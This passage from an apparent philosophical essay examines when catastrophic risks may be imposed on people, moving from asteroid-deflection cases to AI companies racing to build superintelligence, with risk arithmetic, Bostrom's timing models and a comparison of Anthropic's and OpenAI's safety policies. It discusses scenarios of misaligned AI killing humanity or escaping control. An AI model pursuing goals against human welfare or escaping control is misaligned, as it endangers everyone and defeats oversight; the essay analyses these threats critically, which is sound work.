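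Hansson's condition also involves a comparison, because a system can only work to someone's advantage compared with something else. Almost any traffic system is better for the cyclist than having no roads, so that baseline would make the condition too easy to meet. Comparing the system with the best possible arrangement for her would make the condition too hard to meet, since everyone else could demand the same. The word "fair" has to exclude systems that give her a small advantage when an equally workable one would give her a reasonable share. Applying the condition therefore requires looking at other systems, but not ranking them all by total welfare.

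A risk of killing everyone is hard to justify as part of such an exchange. If the hill dwellers accept a danger this year, the people on the coast can accept one for them next year, but nobody can return the favour after a catastrophe that leaves no survivors. A policy with that risk could still pass if it improved each person's own prospects, as deflecting the asteroid would. But its backers could not defend it by arguing that the risks people accept for each other even out over time.

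Knutsson lists several factors that make a risk harder to justify even when the expected benefits outweigh the expected harms. It is worse to endanger people who haven't consented, worse if the benefit goes to someone else, and worse still if that someone is the person who decides. He also thinks the kind of benefit matters. A driver may take slightly less care than usual to get a badly injured stranger to hospital, but not to make a passenger's pleasant journey more pleasant. If the hill dwellers learned that the officials who ordered the spraying all owned houses on the coast, they would have a further reason to object, though their chance of being poisoned would be the same.

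### Consent and collective authority

Out of respect for the person at risk, a surgeon must ask for consent before operating, and a competent patient may refuse even an operation that would clearly do her good. It seems natural that someone who proposes to endanger millions of people should ask them too.

Häggström, drawing on a 2006 article by Hansson, explains why informed consent doesn't carry over easily to large projects. If each person affected has a veto, one refusal can stop a project, and when a project affects a great many people, somebody will always refuse. If the project can go ahead without everyone's consent, some people will be exposed to its risks after saying no. Hansson thinks it is then inappropriate to speak of informed consent, because individuals cannot opt out.

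A veto also affects other people. A patient who refuses surgery mostly risks her own life, but one person who vetoed the attempt to deflect the asteroid would leave eight billion others in greater danger, and they would not have consented to that either. By Scanlon's test, people could reasonably reject a rule that gave everyone such a veto, because being denied protection could be a far greater burden than losing a vote.

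Häggström concludes that such projects need collective consent through democratic elections in which the risk is a central issue and voters understand it well. He thinks the AI companies he is writing about lack this consent. An election gives each person a say without giving anyone a veto, and those in charge have to defend the policy to people who don't profit from it. But a majority can vote to put the danger on others. The 10,000 people on the coast could outvote the thousand in the hills, who would be no better off for having had a vote. Even if a vote establishes who may decide, Hansson's condition or something like it is still needed to limit their decisions.

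Who gets to vote also matters. American voters could authorise their government to keep nuclear weapons, but they could not speak for people in Brazil or Zambia who might die in a nuclear winter. No existing body represents everyone alive, and nobody can poll the unborn. Treaties between elected governments would come closer to representing everyone than a decision by one country. A policy that endangers the whole world will therefore lack full authority even when a government has done everything it could to obtain that authority, though this is much better than not having tried.

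### The right policy from the wrong hands

Suppose astronomers discover the asteroid ten years before it could hit the Earth. A rich man who owns a rocket correctly works out that the best plan is to use a nuclear explosion, even though it has a 10% chance of causing disaster. He launches the rocket in secret, and the asteroid misses. He improved everyone's prospects, so it may seem that nobody has grounds to complain.

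They do have a complaint, and Scanlon's theory helps to explain it. Suikkanen points out that Scanlon's principles are meant to govern a range of cases. A principle that let anyone endanger the world when he believed his plan beat the alternatives would also cover people who had overlooked an alternative, miscalculated, or stood to profit from the launch. Under another principle, anyone with time to seek public authority would have to do so. The rich man would then face some delay and lose control over the decision, but his own principle leaves everyone else subject to the judgment of whoever is most confident. They can reasonably reject his principle even though he happened to be right.

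One could answer that the secret launch did not beat every alternative, because he could have asked first and then launched the same rocket. That is true if having a say is worth something in itself. But if the options are ranked only by the chance of survival, asking first may be no better, and could be slightly worse if the delay adds any danger. The complaint is therefore about not having a say, which a comparison of risks leaves out.

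The strength of the complaint depends on whether he could have asked permission. If the asteroid were due tomorrow, hardly anyone would blame him for acting alone, just as nobody blames a doctor for treating an unconscious patient without consent. Even with ten years to spare, the complaint is a reason for him to hand over the decision, but not for the world to give up the plan. Most people would want the rocket to succeed once it was on its way.

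The case is hardest when he asks the public and, after a fair and informed debate, they say no. If the explosion would reduce the chance of disaster only from 10.5% to 10%, he should accept their answer, even if he is sure his figures are right. If it would reduce the chance from 30% to 10%, it is much harder to say that he must do nothing. A person's objection to being put at risk without authority can therefore succeed against a policy that is better than every alternative, but probably not when the alternatives are much worse.

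## Building AI that might kill everyone: the argument from 2023 to 2026

Unlike the rich man with the rocket, who was trying to remove a danger he had not created, the companies that build the most capable AI models are creating one, and some of their leaders have warned that it could kill everyone. Häggström recalls that Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, spoke in 2023 of "lights out for all of us" as the worst case. Dario Amodei, who runs the rival company Anthropic, put the risk at 10 to 25%. In May 2023 both men signed a public statement about the risk of extinction from AI.

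The worry was about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Häggström's case for taking it seriously has two parts. People may soon be able to build a machine much better than they are at whatever it takes to gain control of the world. Unless its makers manage to "align" it, as researchers call giving it goals that suit human beings, the machine may put other goals ahead of human welfare. Both claims are controversial, but anyone who accepts them has to decide whether a company may keep building such machines.

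### A danger or a killing?

AI companies do not aim at anyone's death, and nobody's death would help them reach their goals. If a superintelligent model turned out to be harmless, its maker would still get everything it wanted. Building one is therefore a merely dangerous policy, however great the danger. The policy also lacks the conditional intention that made nuclear deterrence so hard to classify, because nobody at the company has resolved to kill people if something happens. But if a developer wanted AI to replace the human race, as a few people do, and built a machine to kill us for that purpose, the policy would have wrongful content.

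A developer whose AI killed people in pursuit of its own goals would not have authorised the killing. The charge against the developer is that it should not have run the risk, just as whether a man did wrong when his pet tiger escaped and attacked someone depends on whether he should have kept a tiger. This makes McMahan's argument about risking wrongdoing hard to apply, even if the AI might be said to kill deliberately.

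The views of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a worldwide ban on advanced AI, make the classification harder to defend. The philosopher Nick Bostrom reports in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that they regard the arrival of superintelligence as almost certain doom. But what someone intends depends on his own beliefs and plans. A company head who thinks the risk is 15% doesn't intend to kill anyone just because his critics think it is 99%. If the critics are right, he is making a terrible, perhaps inexcusable, mistake about how dangerous his policy is.

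Suppose he agreed with them and went ahead anyway. The deaths would still serve no purpose of his, so he would resemble the army that fires nuclear weapons near villages more than the men who planned Hiroshima. Many people would still call him a murderer, as courts do when a killer shows extreme indifference to human life. His position is also worse than the army's in one way, because the army can win its battle even if it kills the villagers, while a developer who kills everyone cannot also cure their diseases. With a 99% chance of killing everyone, he has at most a 1% chance of doing any good. Someone who compared his policy with doing nothing would therefore condemn it about as firmly as someone who called it murder.

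### How much risk is too much?

Häggström compares releasing a new AI model with a taxi ride. The driver reaches a canal just as the bridge begins to lift and offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing all four people in the car. The passenger declines. In August 2025, when OpenAI was about to release GPT-5, Häggström thought Altman had even more reason to hold back than the driver, because nobody could reliably estimate the risk, it extended to the whole world, and Altman, unlike the driver, had not asked first.

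The passenger's choice is easy partly because the wait is only five minutes. If someone in the back were bleeding to death and the hospital were across the canal, a 1% risk might be worth taking. The example therefore doesn't establish a limit on risk that holds whatever the alternatives are.

Häggström also considers how much risk would be acceptable. He would not object to a new model with a 10^-30 chance of ending civilisation, which is smaller than the risk he takes by crossing a street. A one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, which he considers an awful lot for a single product. He gives that number great weight but doesn't treat it as decisive, because decision theorists still disagree about whether to multiply very small probabilities by enormous losses. Counting the 10^16 people who might live on Earth in future would raise the expected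 loss to 10 billion lives. He leaves them out because he thinks people who might be killed by 2030 have reason enough to object.

Whether 8,000 expected deaths is too many depends on what the product does. Bostrom notes that about 170,000 people die every day, so 8,000 die roughly every 68 minutes. On this arithmetic, a model that made a cure for most of these daily deaths arrive one day sooner could be worth the risk, while one that only wrote better advertisements would not be.

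Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working on safety at OpenAI, gave a larger figure in *Should GPT exist?* (February 2023). He defined a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest chance of existential catastrophe they would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He confessed that his own might be as high as 2%.

Häggström treats the 2% as a limit on the extinction risk from continued AI development, and says Aaronson defended it by pointing out that AI might save humanity from other dangers. Aaronson's original claim was narrower, because the 2% was the risk he would accept in exchange for one extraordinary benefit. In a second post, in March 2023, he explained that he had not meant it as a forecast. When he did make a forecast, he gave about a 2% chance that the AI race would play a central part in human extinction, and a similar or higher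 chance that it would play a central part in saving humanity. He already thought the risk of catastrophe this century from war, climate change and other causes was far above 2%. On balance he favoured going on with AI research, with extreme caution.

Aaronson was therefore comparing alternatives, so his 2% does not support running the same risk for a slightly better chatbot. He had also warned that refusing a technology has consequences. In his view, the activists who fought nuclear power in the 1970s and 1980s helped cause the climate crisis by making the world more dependent on fossil fuels. They had compared nuclear power with an imaginary world in which nobody would burn coal instead.

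Häggström points out that if 2% is a limit, it cannot apply separately to each release. A company that accepts a 2% risk for one model would presumably accept it for the next, and so would its rivals. If the risks are independent, the chance of surviving *n* releases is 0.98^*n*. It first falls below half at the 35th release, to 49.3%, which makes extinction more likely than survival. To keep the total risk of 35 releases at 2%, each could carry only about a 1 in 1,700 chance of catastrophe.

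The risks of real releases are unlikely to be independent. If the main doubt is whether an alignment method works, and several models built with it behave well, the next similar model is probably less dangerous than the first seemed. A much more capable model might bring back the doubt, because a method can work on weak systems and fail on strong ones. The figure of thirty-five is therefore not a prediction, but the total still matters more than the risk of any one release.

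Häggström puts the limit far above 10^-30 and far below the present risk, which he judges to be a double-digit percentage, without giving a figure. He thinks developers should have to show before deployment that the risk is small. Even a limit this vague can be clearly exceeded. But people who accept a double-digit risk usually say that the alternative is worse, meaning either a world without superintelligence or one in which somebody else builds it.

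### A world in which nobody builds it

Bostrom compares the choice to develop superintelligence with that of a patient deciding whether to have a risky operation for a disease that will otherwise kill him. He thinks the comparison with Russian roulette is misleading, because a roulette player would be safe if he put the gun down. Everyone alive will die of something anyway, and a well-aligned superintelligence might cure diseases and reverse ageing.

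His simplest model compares launching superintelligence at once with never launching it. He assumes that people now have an average of 40 years left. If the launch goes well, their yearly risk of death falls permanently to that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%, which gives an average of 1,400 years. If it goes badly, everyone dies immediately. With a chance *x* of disaster, the launch increases life expectancy if

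(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

or if *x* is below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If success added only 20 years, the cut-off would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33%.

It also depends on valuing the thousandth year of life as highly as the next one. Bostrom acknowledges that few people would take a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately. Someone for whom 1,400 years would be only twice as good as 40 should accept at most a 50% risk. Bostrom's later models allow for this, but they use a much milder preference from health economics, which would lower the simple model's cut-off only to about 93%.

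The averages don't show how people's interests conflict. Suppose success would add 20 years to everyone's life. An old woman with eight years left gains from a launch if the risk is below 71%, but a young man with sixty years left gains only if it is below 25%. At a risk of 50%, launching would help her at his expense. Bostrom recognises that old, sick and poor people generally have more reason to want an early launch, and argues that giving priority to the worst off would favour an earlier date. Contractualists would also have to consider how much each person could lose, which is far more for the young man.

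In a footnote, Bostrom says that the chance of disaster could more generally stand for the expected share of humanity that a launch would kill. Some readers objected that the simple model would then approve of killing 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years, because the average would be 42 years, slightly more than the 40 expected without a launch. Most people would find this monstrous, and a 97% chance of killing everyone seems no better, since it would probably leave no survivors. The objection shows that a policy can raise everyone's life expectancy and still be impossible to justify to the people it kills, though it doesn't show that a launch with a small risk would be wrong.

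Bostrom counts only people who are already alive and leaves future generations for later work. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström finds this shocking from a philosopher known for stressing how many people could live in the far future. He also thinks most people would refuse even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for a chance of living to a thousand. He objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. Bostrom could reply that people may misjudge their own interests, but Häggström calls it paternalistic to override their wishes for that reason when everyone's life is at stake.

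Bostrom says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. Häggström considers this an easy way to avoid responsibility, since an author chooses which half of a problem to publish first. He also feared that the paper would encourage people like Amodei. By mid-February 2026 it had reached Amodei's colleague Clark (2026), an Anthropic co-founder, who introduced it in issue 445 of his newsletter *Import AI* with a headline saying that superintelligence could save lives, "so we should go for it".

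### Waiting

The simple model leaves out launching later, the most obvious alternative to an immediate launch. The surgical patient can wait for a better surgeon, and researchers may learn to make superintelligence safer during a delay. Bostrom devotes most of his paper to delay.

People go on dying while a launch is delayed. Suppose the launch now has a 50% chance of killing everyone, and safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. The first year of waiting cuts the risk by about five percentage points. About 2.5% of people die during that year, but the launch would have had a 50% chance of killing them anyway, so the loss is equivalent to only about 1.25 points and waiting is clearly worthwhile. As the risk falls, each further year removes less of it, and more of the people who die waiting would have lived to benefit from a successful launch. Eventually the gain from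 waiting another year no longer exceeds the loss.

Bostrom gives a formula for that moment. Let *p* be the initial risk, *r* the rate at which it falls, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. The best time to wait is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

or zero if that comes out negative. In the example this gives about 9.4 years, by which time the risk has fallen to 18.6%. If the initial risk is 20%, the best delay is only about eight months. Bostrom finds that the best delay is usually less than ten years unless the initial risk is very high and safety research is slow.

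Häggström complains that in some versions of the model, an immediate launch is optimal even at a risk of 95%. In the basic version, that happens only if research reduces the risk by less than about 0.06% a year. Waiting then makes so little difference that the choice is again between launching now and never launching. The ordinary result, a launch with an 18.6% chance of killing everybody, is more troubling.

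That result changes if one cares about the survival of humanity as well as the people now alive. Suppose that without superintelligence there is a 0.1% chance each year that some other disaster wipes out humanity, and that a successful launch removes this danger. If the launch risk again starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, someone who wanted only to maximise humanity's chance of survival would wait about 38 years, until the launch risk was below 1%. Ordinary deaths in the meantime would not affect that calculation, because new people would be born.

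The figure of 0.1% is invented, and a higher one would justify an earlier launch. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, concludes that delay tends to reduce the total risk to humanity when AI is more dangerous than other threats, and to increase it when the other threats are worse. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, was surprised at how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He also found that selfish people who value their own survival should accept greater risks, which is worrying if such people make the decision.

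So even a comparison with a world without superintelligence rarely supports launching at today's level of risk, provided safety research is making reasonable progress. Bostrom recommends moving quickly until the technology exists and then pausing before full deployment, because researchers would learn most from studying the finished system. In many of his models the pause lasts months or a few years. But a developer can pause only as long as its competitors let it, and Bostrom worries that a badly managed pause would move the work to less scrupulous companies or into secret government programmes.

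### Someone else will build it

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks the whole case for building superintelligence now depends on other developers. He had spent nearly seven years at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, working largely on the risks of AI, and in November 2025 he was about to join Anthropic to help shape the character of its model Claude. He wrote then that the technology companies like Anthropic were building had at least a 10% chance of destroying humanity's future. He thought Anthropic might well play an important part in that outcome, and that no company had an adequate plan for avoiding it.

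Carlsmith did not think the medical or economic benefits currently justified the danger, even for an entirely selfish person, since a few years' delay would probably serve that person better too. The only viable justification he could find was that someone else might build superintelligence anyway. He also thought that no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone, and that a wiser and better coordinated world would forbid all of them to continue. But he did not think Anthropic should shut down on its own.

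These views are compatible, because one can believe that nobody should be allowed to do something and also that stopping while everyone else carries on would make matters worse. A fishing captain may want a ban on catching cod and still see no point in staying in harbour alone. But if he keeps fishing, he takes some of the last cod himself, so he needs to be right about what the other boats will do.

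"Someone else will build it" can support two claims. A developer may mean that its own participation makes no difference, because the danger will be the same whoever builds the AI. Or it may mean that its participation reduces the danger, because otherwise someone more careless would build the AI first. Only the second claim is a reason to build. The first at most removes a reason to stop, so the developer must still explain why it should take part in something so dangerous.

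An invented example shows what the second claim requires. A careful developer is deciding whether to enter the race to build superintelligence. The risk that everyone dies is 15% if it builds superintelligence first and 30% if another developer does. If the careful developer enters, there is a 95% chance that someone builds superintelligence, and in 40% of those cases the careful developer is first. The average risk if superintelligence is built is then 0.4 × 15% + 0.6 × 30%, or 24%, and the total risk if the careful developer enters is 0.95 × 24%, or 22.8%.

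If the careful developer stays out, there is less money, talent and competition, so the chance that someone succeeds is only 75%. The remaining developers are all careless, so the total risk is 0.75 × 30%, or 22.5%. Entering the race therefore raises the risk by 0.3 percentage points, or 24 million expected deaths, even though the careful developer is twice as safe as its rivals.

Small changes to the figures reverse the result:

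| Change to the example | Risk if it enters | Risk if it stays out |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 22.8% | 22.5% |
| It is first half the time instead of 40% | 21.4% | 22.5% |
| Its own risk is 10% instead of 15% | 20.9% | 22.5% |
| Without it, someone succeeds with a chance of 80% | 22.8% | 24.0% |
| Without it, someone succeeds with a chance of 95% | 22.8% | 28.5% |
| Its entry makes rivals hurry, raising their risk to 33% | 24.5% | 22.5% |
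| The risk is 99% whoever is first | 94.1% | 74.3% |

Entering helps most when the chance that someone builds superintelligence is 95% whether or not the careful developer enters, which is what people mean when they say it will be built "anyway". If entering does not change that chance, it can only help, as long as it does not make anyone more reckless. But entering also adds skilled people, money and competition, so the developer cannot assume that the chance stays the same. In the original example, the developer should enter only when the chance would still be above 76% if it stayed out.

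The last row shows that the argument has little force for anyone who agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares. If superintelligence is almost certain to kill everyone no matter who builds it, no developer is a safer choice, and an additional one only makes it more likely that someone will build it.

The table counts only the risk of death from superintelligence. Bostrom would add that if nobody builds it, people lose the chance of much longer lives. On the other hand, staying out may only delay superintelligence, and if safety research continues during the delay, the rivals' 30% risk may fall. The careful developer could also enter and use any lead it gained to pause and take extra precautions. Bostrom finds this kind of pause relatively attractive because it needs no new government powers and ends when a competitor catches up. But he thought that any lead in 2026 was only a few months, which leaves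 little time to cut a 30% risk to 15%.

Carlsmith expects Anthropic to do more good than harm, though he is less sure of this than he would like. His main reason is that leading AI companies are well placed to do some valuable things, such as sharing safety research on their most capable models and pressing for the right regulation, and Anthropic is unusually likely to do them. He thinks this outweighs what the company adds to the AI race and to other dangers. He feels worse about the AI industry when he imagines it without Anthropic. But he points out that one also has to imagine what its staff would be doing instead, and some might be making other companies safer or helping governments regulate them.

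### What each developer can say

Every developer can make the same argument, and several have. According to Häggström, the founders of DeepMind, now part of Google, set out to build superintelligence for the good of humanity. OpenAI's founders had a similar aim and did not trust DeepMind. The founders of Anthropic, and later those of Elon Musk's xAI, did not trust OpenAI. Each new company was supposed to be safer than the existing ones, but it also added to the competition.

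Developers cannot all be safer than the rest. If the developer in the example believes that its own risk is 10%, it will expect entering to reduce the total from 22.5% to 20.9%. But if its model is actually as dangerous as everyone else's, entering will raise the total to 28.5%. Even an accurate estimate might not justify entering. When several companies are each willing to stop if the others do, each can truthfully say that stopping alone would achieve little, but together they produce the race that they all use as an excuse. Häggström compares this to people always choosing what is best for themselves when everyone would be better off cooperating. He adds that explaining why companies behave this way does not excuse them.

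Carlsmith replies that some competitors say they will go ahead whatever anyone else does. An agreement among cautious developers would not bind them, and one developer's restraint would give them no reason to stop. This is a fair answer about those competitors, but the developer has to know who they are and how likely they are to succeed without it. It should not count a rival as unstoppable merely because nobody has tried to reach an agreement. Häggström makes a similar point about China, whose leaders he thinks are probably no keener than American ones to destroy the world.

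The reply also works only while nobody can restrain the other developers. A developer that relies on it should want governments to stop the whole race, since it claims to be taking part only because they haven't. Carlsmith accepts this and thinks Anthropic should be ready to support the right kind of effort to prevent anyone from building superintelligence until people understand much better how to do it safely.

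### What the people at risk can answer

Someone who might die can object that a developer can't justify endangering her by saying that another company would have done so anyway. This seems right when the developer adds nothing to her safety. If a man robs a house because a burglar is waiting at the corner to do the same, the owner can still demand her money back.

A developer that reduces the danger has a better answer. If entering the race cuts the total risk from 28.5% to 22.8%, everyone alive is safer, and the developer can defend its decision to each of them, much as a government could defend deflecting the asteroid. They may still ask why the developer did not use its money and influence to try to stop the race, which might have made them even safer. They can also object that nobody gave a private company the authority to decide.

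The total also doesn't show how much of the danger would come from the careful developer. In the original example, its own machine has a 5.7% chance (0.95 × 0.4 × 15%) of killing everyone, compared with zero if it stays out. Its marginal risk is only 0.3 percentage points, because its machine would often displace a more dangerous one. Someone who judges by outcomes will consider only the 0.3 points. But anyone who thinks that killing people is worse than failing to protect them will also count the 5.7%, and will approve of entering only if it makes the world considerably safer. McMahan thought that only very much worse consequences could override his objection to nuclear deterrence. By a similar standard, cutting the total risk from 22.5% to 21.4% would not be enough to justify entering.

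A ceiling on the risk that any one developer may create would also forbid a risk of 5.7%, and that might leave everyone facing 28.5% instead of 22.8%. As with the asteroid, such a rule would be hard to explain to the people it was meant to protect. Unlike the asteroid, though, other developers may respond to what anyone does, by slowing down, speeding up or signing a treaty.

After deciding to enter, the careful developer still has to decide whether to launch. By the time it has a finished machine, it knows more about the danger and about how close its rivals are. If they are two years behind, it can spend much of that time making the machine safer, and an argument that assumed they would launch next month no longer applies. The developer therefore has to make its case again before each dangerous step.

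### Who supplies the figures

Companies that want to build superintelligence usually also estimate how careful they are, how careless their rivals are and what would happen without them. In the original example, entering becomes the safer choice if the careful developer's chance of being first is just over 42% instead of 40%. Nobody can forecast a race that accurately, and a company that stands to make billions will find it easy to believe the higher figure.

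Häggström suspects that glory and ambition influence Amodei more than profit does, and warns that high intelligence does not stop people from finding reasons to do what they already want to do. Carlsmith openly acknowledged that owning shares in Anthropic could bias him, and that working among people who believe in the company could change his views. He still planned to accept the shares for the time being, partly so that he could do good by donating money, and to keep the decision under review.

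Someone with a stake in the decision can still be right. Employees know things about their models and competitors that outsiders don't, and a company that ignored its own estimates would be no safer. Critics can also have reasons to exaggerate. The natural response is to have someone without a stake check the figures, and to let a developer enter only if entering still looks safer under unfavourable assumptions. In the table, entering is safer by 5.7 percentage points if superintelligence is equally likely either way. That advantage would disappear if staying out reduced the chance of superintelligence from 95% to 76%.

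The figures can also change after a company has entered the race, and by then it has staff, investors and customers who want it to continue. Carlsmith thinks there may come a time when Anthropic should drop out and devote itself to safety research and public advocacy, and he wishes he were more confident that it would.

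## What developers' safety rules compare, 2023 to 2026

A developer that wants people to believe it would drop out can say in advance what would make it stop. Anthropic did this in September 2023 with its Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI (2025) dates the first edition of its Preparedness Framework to that December. Both policies are voluntary, and each company can rewrite its own. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's policy was the first of its kind, and eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones.

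### Pausing whatever rivals do

In its first policy, Anthropic defined levels of capability and the protections that each level would require. It promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level. For example, if a model might soon be able to help a science graduate make a biological weapon, Anthropic would have had to make the model hard to misuse and hard to steal, or wait until it could. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists commitments to halt development among the features that companies' policies share.

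In the 2026 edition of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic wrote that it had previously committed to reducing the risk from its own models to acceptable levels "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same".

This was a risk ceiling without a number. Britain's HSE could set numerical ceilings because it had records of workplace deaths. Nobody has such records for AI catastrophes, so Anthropic had to describe a dangerous ability and then judge whether its protections were good enough.

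Those judgements became harder as the models improved. In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. It admitted that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and took more subjective judgement than it wanted. A cautious company could treat any such doubt as a reason to stop, but it would then stop often, sometimes unnecessarily.

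### OpenAI's clause about other developers

OpenAI added a provision about competitors to its safety rules in April 2025. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) concerns "severe harm", meaning thousands of people killed or badly hurt, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. A model with "High" capability could significantly increase an existing danger of this kind, for instance by helping novices make known biological weapons. A model with "Critical" capability could create a new kind of danger. OpenAI promised not to deploy a High model without sufficient safeguards, and to have safeguards for a Critical model even during development.

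The framework has a section headed "Marginal risk". It deals with the possibility that another developer builds or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may adjust its own safeguards in that area, but only on these conditions:

- It judges that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm".
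- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards "at a level more protective than the other AI developer" and shares information to back this up.

OpenAI reasoned that a rival's careless release could raise the risk to the world and limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards could lower it. Even outside such emergencies, its Safety Advisory Group considers the baseline risk from other companies' models, among other factors, when assessing whether a new model's safeguards are sufficient.

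The reasoning is strongest for misuse. If another company's chatbot already explains to anyone who asks how to grow a dangerous pathogen, terrorists will use that chatbot. OpenAI's refusals then protect few people and still hinder honest biologists. The reasoning is much weaker for a model that might do harm on its own initiative, because each model that escapes adds a danger, however many have escaped already. OpenAI distinguishes malicious users from misaligned models elsewhere in the framework, but the clause applies to safeguards against both.

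Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause and asked Max Tegmark for comment. He is president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from AI. One worry is that the clause could lead to a race to the bottom, which OpenAI meant its third condition to prevent. But a developer can be more protective than a very careless competitor and still have weak safeguards, so the public depends mainly on the condition about overall risk.

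### Five small additions

That condition has its own weakness. Suppose the risk of an AI catastrophe is already 10%, and five developers are each about to launch a model that would add one percentage point. Each says, truthfully, that its addition is small compared with the existing risk. All five launch, and the risk rises to 15%. If the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people, each developer has added 80 million expected deaths, for a total of 400 million.

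All five developers did their sums correctly, but they wrongly judged the size of the risk they added by comparing it with the risk already there. An extra percentage point causes as many expected deaths on top of 10% as it does on top of zero. The comparison also makes the same addition look smaller as the existing risk grows. One point increases the first developer's starting risk of 10% by a tenth, but increases the fifth's 14% by only a fourteenth.

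Measuring every model against the same fixed baseline would help. In one part of its framework, OpenAI assesses how much a model helps a novice make a biological weapon compared with the tools available in 2021, which measures the total change since then. A company that compared each model with those released the month before might find only a slight change every time, even if the changes added up to a disaster.

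The alternative is a ceiling on the combined risk. If the ceiling were 12%, only two of the five could launch. No company can apply such a rule by itself, because someone with authority over all five would have to decide which two. Huemer found the same difficulty with juries.

A small marginal risk can still be a good defence when a developer displaces a more dangerous one, as people who say that others will build superintelligence anyway often claim. In the case of the five developers, none displaces another, so every added point raises the total risk. A company that calls its marginal risk low should therefore explain whether its model replaces something worse or adds a little to a risk that is already large.

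### Why Anthropic withdrew its promise

Anthropic replaced its policy on February 24, 2026, and dropped the unconditional promise to pause. It said that the total risk depends on many developers. It argued that if one paused while the others continued without strong protections, the least careful would set the pace and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments had not seemed sensible "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer.

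Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen but said it wanted to be prepared. It was therefore relying on a forecast of what other developers would do, whereas OpenAI's clause applies only after another developer has acted.

Anthropic's new policy keeps the old ceiling as a recommendation for all leading developers, alongside the company's own plans. For models that could help expert teams create new biological weapons, for instance, Anthropic recommends that a developer make a strong argument that attackers will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself promises protections at least as strong as those it already has, but says it cannot commit to following the industry-wide recommendations unilaterally.

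An appendix sets out when competitors' conduct would bind Anthropic to do more:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and to delay until it has one or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument of this kind | To match or exceed their overall protection, and to delay until it can |
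| A competitor has a significantly better precaution that Anthropic could adopt at a similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay |

The promise in the first row amounts to a ceiling that applies only while Anthropic can keep to it without falling behind. A good argument for such a rule is that if a much more careless company took the lead, a pledge to stop would endanger the people it was meant to protect, as a ban on deflecting the asteroid would.

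Anthropic and OpenAI both compare themselves with competitors, but their rules differ when nobody knows what competitors are doing, which is most of the time. Anthropic's strictest promise applies only if there is clear evidence that it is ahead, so without that evidence the company is free to continue. OpenAI has to confirm a rival's conduct before it relaxes its safeguards, so they stay in place until it does. For a danger on this scale, OpenAI's arrangement is safer, at least on paper.

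Anthropic attached conditions to arguments from marginal risk, which it defines as arguments that its systems' risks are relatively lower given the risks that other AI systems unavoidably pose. If it relies partly on such an argument when the industry as a whole is running a high risk, it must publish what it knows about its competitors, what good it expects to do by continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. The chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy normally make the decision, but if the argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve it. The Trust is a separate body meant to keep the company to its public mission.

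The company also promised to say when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the total. A developer in the invented case then couldn't publish only its own one point. It would also have to publish the 15%, though doing so wouldn't make that risk acceptable.

Some critics thought Anthropic had given up the point of having a policy. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that the company was basically abandoning hard commitments and would instead decide, using arguments it found reasonable, that the benefits exceeded the risks. He credited the company with honesty, since he thought withdrawing the promise openly was better than breaking it silently.

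An unconditional promise is also useful to other people. If a company has said where it will stop, a competitor that would like to stop can count on it to do so, which it can't if the company will only decide at the time. By withdrawing its promise, Anthropic may have made the cooperation it hopes for a little harder to achieve. However, a promise doesn't reassure a competitor if nobody expects the company to keep it.

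In April Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause in any circumstances. By version 3.4, in July, its *Responsible Scaling Policy* also said that the company "would strongly consider pausing" even in situations the appendix does not cover. These changes give some indication of the company's intentions, but they don't commit it to anything, because no rule had ever prevented it from being more careful than it had promised.

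### Precaution as a public duty

Governments can set limits that companies cannot rewrite when competition increases. In July 2025 the European Union published a Code of Practice to help developers of general-purpose AI comply with its AI Act. A company that signs the safety part of the Code must set criteria in advance for accepting large-scale risks, and may go ahead with a model only if the model meets them. These criteria put a ceiling on risk, although the company writes them itself.

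The Code also allows a company to do less testing when a model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The company must know the reference model well and have no good reason to consider it unacceptably dangerous. The comparison therefore saves the company from repeating work, but the company cannot use it to justify a dangerous model by pointing to a competitor's more dangerous one. OpenAI now publishes a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, as its public summary under the Code.

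Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that international law already requires states to reduce the risk that AI will end humanity. They rely on the precautionary principle, under which states should not put off preventive measures for lack of scientific certainty when delay could have irreversible consequences. They also rely on the right to life, which they think obliges states to protect people from threats as well as not to kill them. They acknowledge that lawyers still disagree about the precautionary principle's exact content, so their conclusion is not settled law.

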